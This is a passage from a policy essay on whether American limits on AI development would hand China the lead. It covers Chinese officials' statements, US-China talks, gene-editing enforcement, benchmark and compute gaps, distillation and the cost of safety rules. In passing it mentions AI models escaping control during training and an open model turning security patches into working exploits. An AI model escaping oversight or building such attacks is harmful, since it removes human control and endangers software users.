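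President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI in a public speech in Shanghai that month. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, believes it was the first time he had spoken of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for independence from foreign technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more pre-release testing of what models can do.

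China could start such testing quickly. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. The Chinese government already makes companies register and test their models, so it could add questions about hacking or biological weapons to those tests, whereas the American testing programme of June 2026 is voluntary. But testing before release would not stop a model from escaping during training or causing harm inside the company that built it. On the evidence so far, the sceptic is right that China has hardly limited capability, though it has more of the regulatory machinery for doing so than the United States.

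### Is the Chinese state racing to build AGI?

China's main AI policy is about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ Initiative, which Cowhig (2026) describes as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. It covers six areas, including science and industry. The State Council wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, targets that don't require AGI. In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and seven other departments added a plan for AI in consumption (Trivium China, 2026).

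The current Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) has a similar emphasis. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called on the country to take the lead in using AI in industry, and asked for better AI laws and ethical standards.

Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, told officials to take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously. The word can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so the instruction may have been about AGI or about chatbots. The city of Beijing, which has a state-backed institute for *tongyong* AI, published measures to promote it the following month. DeepSeek's founder has said publicly that his goal is AGI. The AI+ Initiative itself promotes automated research and development, which could produce AI that improves AI even if nobody set out to build AGI.

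China's chip purchases are better evidence of what it expects from AI than its slogans are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expected AGI to decide the competition by 2028 would presumably buy every chip it could get. Preferring domestic chips makes more sense if the competition will last decades. This inference isn't certain, because Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad until Washington tightened the rules that month.

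The public evidence suggests that China has a government that wants AI used everywhere and companies that want AGI, rather than a secret crash programme to build it. Even if China isn't racing towards AGI, it probably wouldn't stop if the United States stopped alone, because its government would still want AI for factories, hospitals and policing.

### China's replies to the calls for a slowdown

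On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and China's foreign ministry replied on Monday. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Guo wanted all parties to work together.

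The state-run Global Times quoted experts to explain the objection. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, suspected that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Ma is applying the persistence premise to the Americans. He assumes they will go on regardless, just as Americans assume China will.

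Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan is weak evidence about what it would accept in a treaty, because the plan would have kept China in second place throughout. Almost any government would reject that, including one that would welcome an equal limit on both sides.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article the day after Amodei's essay came out, so Chen had probably written his before the essay appeared. He called for China to quickly set up a system for controlling AI risks, so that the technology could develop in a healthy and orderly way (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) links this call to the Five-Year Plan's aim of modernising national security. Chen also wanted China to seize the initiative in AI, which he called a strategic battleground among the major powers.

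金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) quotes him listing six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the party's rule. The next two were automated hacking, where he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model, and espionage. The others were foreign restrictions on technology, disruption of society and a transformation of warfare. None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. A minister with these worries might be more interested in an agreement to keep hacking tools from criminals than in one to slow AI research.

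The most detailed reply came from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing down. Gao Wen, who runs a large laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and new designs coexist, and asked for mandatory reporting of incidents.

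But Gao would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed law includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so the two men may want to restrict some of the same systems. It is hard to know in advance which systems those are. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that even the companies building the leading models might not know beforehand when one would cross its limits.

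Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, presents these speakers as leaders, but they advise the government and don't decide its policy. Sceptics often complain that Chinese speakers give up nothing by making statements about safety. That is true, and it applies equally to their statements about refusing to slow down. Neither Gao, who told an audience in Hong Kong that development comes first, nor Xi, who mentioned loss of control, lost anything by speaking. The months of delay that companies suffered in 2023 were a real sacrifice, but China accepted them mostly to control information.

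### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's administration took up the subject in 2026. Around Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May, Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about keeping the most powerful models away from groups such as terrorists, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel and a regular dialogue, and both governments announced the agreement, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents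 would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

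The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific safety mechanism in its account, and by December the status of the new dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

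The American side has offered to exchange methods for testing models before release. China has proposed shared rules and technical standards, preferably through the United Nations, and a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. Neither government has publicly offered to limit how powerful a model it trains. Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Nobody has proposed a limit in negotiations that would bind both countries equally, so China has never had to accept or refuse one.

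Even willing leaders would have trouble turning talks into an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is in charge of evaluating AI models or deciding on their release, let alone negotiating with China about them. In China, at least half a dozen ministries and agencies similarly share responsibility for AI.

### Embryos and He Jiankui

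China had rules against heritable genome editing long before anyone tried it. In 2003 the health ministry banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. That year the science and health ministries issued separate stem cell research guidelines that set the 14-day limit and forbade scientists to implant research embryos. Neither document made a violation a crime.

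He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, broke these rules. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. He hoped to make the children resistant to HIV, although doctors already had a safe way for these couples to have uninfected babies. Twin girls were born in 2018, and another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

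The world learned about the twins in November 2018 from journalists and from He's own videos. The website of the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, published an article praising his work as a breakthrough, then deleted it. Officials suspended his research within days. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he had forged an ethics approval, sentenced him to three years in prison, and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since editing an embryo wasn't itself a crime, the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally.

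China then closed that gap. Its new Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Two months later, an amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones up to seven. In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethical guideline that rules out any clinical use of heritable editing but leaves room for laboratory research.

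Schaefer was right in 2016 that China relied on guidelines, but Chinese law on heritable editing is now harsher than the American spending restriction. A Chinese scientist who repeated He's experiment would risk prison. The persistence premise is therefore false for China's current policy on edited babies, though a future government could change the law.

The sceptic could make a similar point about embryos as about AI, since China punishes the birth of edited children but permits research on edited embryos. But while a company can learn how to build a more powerful AI without releasing one to the public, a country cannot get healthier or cleverer citizens from embryos that scientists destroy after two weeks. A ban on implantation therefore blocks the advantage that Metzl and Miller feared, if officials enforce it.

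Chinese scientists have shown similar restraint over the 14-day limit on growing human embryos. In 2023 two Chinese teams reported that they had kept monkey embryos alive in the laboratory until day 25, which suggests that Chinese scientists could at least attempt something similar with human embryos. In 2025 Chinese scientists cautiously proposed extending the human limit, asking for permission as British scientists have done.

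### Deaths in gene-editing trials

He Jiankui's conviction could make Chinese enforcement look better than it is. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, Qiu (2026) describes Mei, a girl in Shanghai with a rare mutation linked to developmental delay. Her condition was mild and improving. Her parents paid a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University $860,000 to develop a gene therapy for her alone. The therapy was meant to treat a patient, so it would not have passed any change to later generations.

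In March 2025 doctors injected trillions of virus particles carrying gene editors into her spinal cord. She developed a fever and kidney failure, and died within days. The team published its laboratory findings in *Nature* a year later without mentioning her death or her family's money, and Chinese media celebrated the work as a world-class breakthrough.

The journal *Science* revealed the death in July 2026, and an investigation by the Shanghai government confirmed the failures in November. The consent form had not warned that Mei might die. The hospital had approved the treatment before it had results from monkeys, which showed liver and kidney damage after similar treatment. In August the news site STAT reported another death, in a gene-editing trial led by the Shanghai company HuidaGene. That death had gone undisclosed for about 15 months, and the team included it when it published its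 findings in October. Several researchers told Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose such harm.

Patients die in properly run trials too, and the failures here were in consent, approval and disclosure. As in the He case, officials acted after journalists had exposed the problem. If nobody had talked, the authorities might never have found out, or might have preferred not to know. This complicates the argument that Chinese law proves China restrains its scientists.

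The deaths don't help the China-race argument much, though. They show hospitals and scientists chasing money and prestige, with no sign of a state plan to overtake America. Hiding a fatal reaction also doesn't improve a country's medicine, because it leaves the next team to repeat the mistake. The revelations have already led to warnings against using Chinese trial data to develop drugs in the United States. An American rule that requires honest reporting may slow a trial, but it also makes the results more trustworthy.

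### What China might do under a verified agreement

No one has seen how China would behave under a limit on AI or embryo research that bound both countries and that each could check, but its record under other agreements offers some guidance. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make foam. Chinese officials inspected factories and seized illegal supplies, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

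Chinese companies cheated, foreign instruments detected the emissions, and the government acted. This was better than the persistence premise would lead us to expect, but CFC-11 was an easy case. Factories had substitutes, the gas gave China no military advantage, and other countries had paid into a fund that helped China give it up. China would also expect something in return for slowing its AI companies, but Amodei's plan offers it little besides a lower risk of disaster.

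Inspections would also have to be independent of Chinese regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on how treaties might fail inside the countries that sign them, argues that Chinese agencies routinely serve political or industrial interests. It cites the financial company Ant Group, whose share sale was halted at the last minute in 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulation. A certificate of compliance from such an agency would be reliable only if the leadership wanted to comply. The Ant case also shows that Beijing can stop one of its largest companies within days when it wants to.

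The claim that no agreement would stop China remains untested for AI. Whether an agreement would work depends partly on what the other side offers and partly on whether compliance can be inspected. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so other countries can measure it, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. Edited children would be even harder to detect, because they look like any other children. An agreement on heritable editing would have to rely on each country policing its own clinics, as Chinese law already requires China to do.

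## Measurements of the AI lead and of what limits cost

Without an agreement, any limit would delay only the United States, so whether the country can accept one depends on how far ahead it is. By most tests of AI models, the American lead in late 2026 is between two and ten months. Measured in chips, it looks more like a year or two.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by scoring the follower's newest model on a set of tests and finding how much earlier the leader's models first reached that score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary models on sale. On 3 December, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

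The measured lag depends on the day chosen. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days, and it has grown by a day every day since. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting from then gives 52 days. A follower that gets within two months of the leader and then releases nothing for three months is five months behind just before its next release. Lags measured on release days therefore make the race look closer than it usually is.

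Other tests put China further back. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 162. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that level exactly six months before K3.1 Pro came out. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on the index in the first months of 2026.

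The best open-weight model at hacking in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

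The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or include them in the training data by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap better.

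All of these studies compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and those may be better. Kyle Chan compared the two countries directly in April 2026 testimony to Congress and put China's top models "several months or more" behind, which fits almost every figure above.

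### Models that outsiders can't test

Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lead that matters most for the China-race argument is the one between the best systems inside each country's laboratories, and outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI cancelled a release in September, so it had at least one model that isn't on any chart. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before releasing it to customers.

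American companies have had more reasons than Chinese ones to hold models back this year, including their own safety failures and requests from the White House. Measurements based on public models therefore probably understate the American lead, though nobody knows by how much. Such delays can also make these measurements a misleading guide to how a rule affects the lead. If the government made every American company wait three months before selling a finished model, the measured lead would shrink by about three months even if the laboratories were as far ahead as before. The companies would lose sales, which matters a great deal to David Sacks's version of the argument and much less to Amodei's.

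### Chips and computing power

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. Estimates of this ratio vary even more than the benchmark lags do.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted its cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They inferred which chips Huawei had installed from its sales figures. They concluded that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

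The largest sites are a poor guide to national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many medium-sized buildings. Chip production is a broader measure. Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful, so its total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* But this comparison understates China's computing power, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, or roughly twelve times Horinger's computing power. It expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but Washington restricted such rentals in November.

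The gap looks small when measured by electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But many of those data centres store websites and stream video, and a watt does less AI work in China because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15. Parrack's ratio of nine to one is the most useful for the race argument because it compares whole countries and counts computing power instead of electricity.

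Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, but Chinese models trail American ones by much less than that on most tests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers part of the explanation, which is that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model, which is all a benchmark tests, but it then has too few left to run many experiments at once or to serve hundreds of millions of users. Copying probably explains much of the rest.

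### How quickly discoveries spread

Open models took more than a year to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, reaching its level in July 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. The best-known example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which DeepSeek's R1 followed by 130 days in January 2025, by Raschka's count.

Abiri cites a Stanford report in which the American lead fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He concludes that such a brief lead isn't worth the permanent loss of safety rules. The drop was real, but it ended in early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was narrowest then. These percentages measure the gap in scores rather than time, so two per cent could still take months to close.

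Discoveries can spread through publication, hiring and theft, and also through distillation. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is far cheaper than working out by trial and error how to produce such answers.

Nobody has shown how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. In the summer and autumn of 2026, American laboratories strengthened their defences against it, and three US security agencies took up the issue. Chinese companies then released no flagship model for more than two months, which many people took as proof that they depended on the outputs of American models. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called the most direct counterexample to that view. Moonshot attributes its earlier model, K3, to changes it made in how the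 model is built.

K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than 佘 suggests. Moonshot could have collected American outputs before the defences were in place, or found a way around them, and a company accused of copying would be expected to stress its own inventions. But the two-month lull isn't strong evidence for the other side either, since companies often go that long between flagship models. 佘 also argues that distillation can help a company catch up but not take the lead. This seems right, because a model trained to imitate another has little left to learn once it performs as well as the original.

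Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's answers. If an American company keeps its best system for its own research, competitors can't distill it, though spies might still steal it. Parrack considers the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distillation or theft, and he doubts that American laboratories are on course to keep out a determined state. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because securing a laboratory takes time.

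### Why slowing the leader may slow the follower

If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, R1 would probably have come out later too, though perhaps not by the full six months. This delay to the rival is s in the condition d − s > L, under which a limit makes the home country lose first place. Here d is the home country's delay and L is its lead.

Of the three, s is the hardest to measure. One clue is that the lag has been stable even though AI was advancing quickly. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The lag would be more likely to drift if Chinese companies were working independently. It is also much shorter than the one to two years that Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb would predict from the difference in compute. Chinese companies seem to be making up for their shortage of chips, and copying is the obvious explanation.

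Both clues have other explanations. Public research and better chips help everyone, so two independent groups would progress at similar speeds. Chinese companies may also be tuning their models to well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. The safest approach is to assume that s is greater than zero and check whether the conclusion depends on its size.

### Leads that have lasted

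Only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will need many years to catch up. Copying the machines' mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts is far harder than copying an AI discovery.

That lead is the main reason for the gap in chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but doubt that it will catch up with Nvidia, because export controls keep Huawei from getting the equipment it most needs. So the durability premise is fairly strong for chips and much weaker for models. Anthropic wants democracies not to squander their advantage in compute, and by that standard most safety rules do little harm, because making a company test its model doesn't reduce the number of chips the country has.

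The value of the advantage in chips depends on what AI can do. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed-up is smaller than the difference in compute because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. The advantage is greater when companies put finished models to work, where the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China if their models were equally good.

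### What safety rules cost

Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of recent American safety bills, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two non-profits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company that spent $25 million would be spending a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that the essay expected GPT-6 to cost. People who worked in AI laboratories suggested allowing ten times as much, or 1% of training costs, mostly for staff, complexity and delay. Later rules might raise the total to 2%, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

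If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, then 2% is worth three to six days. Astral Codex Ten considers that the estimate could be ten times too low, but even a 10% increase would be worth only two to four weeks. The calculation leaves out time spent waiting. A company that has to leave a finished model unused until an inspector is free loses weeks without spending much money.

Export policy affects the lead far more than safety tests do, so people concerned mainly with the lead have much more reason to worry about smuggling. The same essay cites a forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Some of the chip sales that American officials have considered could reduce the ratio to about two.

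Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. He says the case for deregulation assumes that a lead will last, that dropping the rules makes companies faster, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. These assumptions correspond to the durability, cost and stakes premises. He doesn't include the persistence premise because he takes the competition for granted.

Much of the research Abiri cites on cost is about pollution rules. Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that pay for some or all of the cost of complying. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, reviewing later studies in 2017, found that such rules generally have little effect on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This research is good evidence against the idea that regulation ruins industries, but weaker evidence that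 safety rules would make AI advance faster, because pollution rules mainly encouraged inventions that reduce pollution. By analogy, AI rules would produce better safety methods, which are worth having but wouldn't win a race unless customers or governments preferred safer products.

Abiri's account of the third assumption conflicts with his account of the first. He argues that racing without rules would put cyberweapons, and later biological weapons, within everyone's reach. But if discoveries spread in months, American rules can delay that only briefly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. No American law can put safeguards on a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. The rapid spread of discoveries weakens the China-race argument's durability premise, but it also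 makes some unilateral limits less useful.

### Where rules do slow companies down

The best evidence that limits on AI would set the US back in the race with China concerns small companies and businesses that use AI. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. They must also tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them and let them appeal. Although the essay otherwise dismisses the race argument, it predicts that the law will surround small organisations with a "constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy", that some will never adopt AI, and that some start-ups will fail early. It argues that this matters for the race because China hopes to win by adopting AI faster.

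That is a prediction, but economists have measured the effects of a similar law, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out roughly a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. None of the apps' developers was building a frontier model, and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. But the study is strong evidence that a rule can hurt small companies much more than lawmakers expect.

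Fixed costs explain much of the difference. A $25 million testing programme would take up 0.1% of a $25 billion budget but 25% of a $100 million one. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by applying its main duties only to the largest developers. A law that imposed the same duties on every start-up could harm American AI while barely affecting the leading companies.

Chinese companies largely caught up despite China's slow chatbot approvals in 2023, so even delaying a release by several months doesn't necessarily decide the race.

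Accidents also cause delays. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. If slower work had prevented those setbacks, OpenAI might have lost no time overall. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can know how many accidents a slower OpenAI would have had.

### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The median estimate was that the postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though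 Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

A six-week delay in training sets progress back only a few days because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods in the meantime. They can use those methods when training starts, so the later model should be better. The delay also applies to only one company, and unless the others wait too, one of them may take the lead for the United States.

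Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. Waiting periods have more effect than a single delay because they apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

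These figures come from a simulation of something that has never happened, so the exact numbers of days aren't very reliable. The forecasters also have a view to defend. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, and a low estimate for Anthropic's delay supports the complaint that Amodei isn't doing enough. But the general pattern is believable, because continued research will make up for part of any delay.

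If the low estimate is right and the six-week delay sets AI development back by only three days, opponents can't say that the delay hands the race to China, and supporters can't say that it gives the world much time to prepare. But tests can be useful even when they are short, since one that takes a week can reveal a fault that would otherwise have caused a disaster.

### Three limits measured against the lead

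The table shows how much of the American lead would remain under different limits if every American company obeyed them and no Chinese company did. It uses estimated leads of three months (Raschka in December), six months (Epoch AI's index) and ten months (the upper figure from private tests). It also assumes that the limits don't slow China at all (s = 0), which is the worst case for them.

| Limit | Delay (d) | If the lead is 3 months | If it is 6 months | If it is 10 months |
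|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Six-week halt to all AI research | 1.5 months | 1.5 months left | 4.5 months left | 8.5 months left |
| Tests that keep each new model out of research for 60 days | 4 months | China 1 month ahead | 2 months left | 6 months left |
| One-year pause | 12 months | China 9 months ahead | China 6 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |

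On any of these estimates, the cost premise is false for ordinary tests. It is also false for a six-week delay, even in the table's extreme case, where all research stops, because 42 days is less than the shortest lag anyone could calculate for K3.1 Pro. The delay that Anthropic actually chose reduces the lead by much less.

Whether the 60-day rule would put the United States behind China depends on which tests measure the lead most accurately and on how much Chinese companies copy American models. With a three-month lead, the United States would fall behind only if the four-month delay set China back by less than one month. If Chinese companies rely on American models as much as their short lag suggests, China would probably lose more than that. Even then, the rule could leave the United States with very little lead for anything else.

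The pause is different because China's reliance on copying wouldn't preserve the American lead. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, and would then have to invent everything themselves with fewer chips. By Parrack's estimate, a Chinese laboratory would then work at about half the American speed. China would therefore end the year about five, three or one months ahead, depending on the estimate of the current American lead, instead of the nine, six or two months expected at full American speed. The United States would still be ahead after a year's pause only on Astral Codex Ten's estimate, derived from compute, that it leads by one to two years. Tests of actual models don't support that estimate.

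The United States could regain a lead it lost during a pause. If American laboratories still did research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, they would overtake China about ten, seven or two months after the pause ended. That might be too late if China's AI systems had begun to build their own successors, because Chinese research might then speed up enough to cancel the American advantage in chips.

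These numbers are a problem for Amodei as well as for people who want a pause. On most tests the lead is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain without falling behind. Stricter chip controls might lengthen it, but otherwise his goal requires China to slow down too. Lifland, who thinks the world needs many years, accepts this. He would have the United States pause at once, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. The negotiators would then have three to ten months before China caught up.

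## A test case: American stem cell funding after 2001

Nobody can yet check most estimates of how much AI limits would set a country back, because no leading country has imposed a strict one. The effects of the 2001 limit on American stem cell funding are easier to judge, because Britain, Israel, Singapore and China went ahead with the research and scholars have since counted each country's papers.

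### What the 2001 policy did

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron, because federal law barred public funding for research that destroys embryos. A scientist can use one embryo to derive a stem cell "line", a population of cells that keeps dividing and that laboratories can share. In August 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to fund work on lines that others had derived without federal money, and invited applications. President Bush put those applications on hold when he took office.

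On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made". Federal money still could not pay for deriving or using lines from newly destroyed embryos, creating embryos for research, or cloning human embryos (White House (2001), in *Fact Sheet*). Bush did not restrict private or state funding. He also promised $250 million that year for research on other stem cells, such as those from adults, umbilical cords and animals (Bush (2001), in *The President's Radio Address*).

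The policy was more restrictive than Clinton's plan, but it also released the first federal grants for this research. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on it, out of roughly $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. The White House had expected more than 60 lines to qualify. Scientists could get only 21 and doubted their quality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. A laboratory that took federal money for approved lines had to keep any work on other lines physically separate, so some Harvard scientists ran two laboratories.

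### The warnings and the Hwang fraud

Warnings that America would fall behind began before Bush's decision. While officials were still debating whether to fund the work, BioCentury's *Pluripotent, but not quite global* reported that American academics risked losing ground to foreign ones. It cited a team from Monash University in Melbourne that had derived two stem cell lines from embryos donated in Singapore.

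The warnings intensified after 2001. In 2004 more than 200 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Bush that leadership had "shifted to the United Kingdom" (The New Atlantis, *The Stem Cell Debates*, 2012). In a House debate the next year, members named South Korea and Singapore. Evan Snyder, a stem cell scientist in California, said Americans had not worried so much about another country beating them in science "since the race to the moon". His colleague Fred Gage called China "the sleeping giant" (BioEdge, *We're trailing China and Singapore, say US scientists*).

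These speakers relied on the persistence and cost premises. They said less about stakes, since a British or Singaporean lead in stem cells threatened nobody. They feared losing treatments, business and talent. One senator, whose 2006 speech appears in Vote Smart's *Fetus Farming Prohibition Act of 2006*, wanted to keep the geneticist Mario Capecchi in Utah. Capecchi was known for his work on mouse stem cells, which the policy did not restrict.

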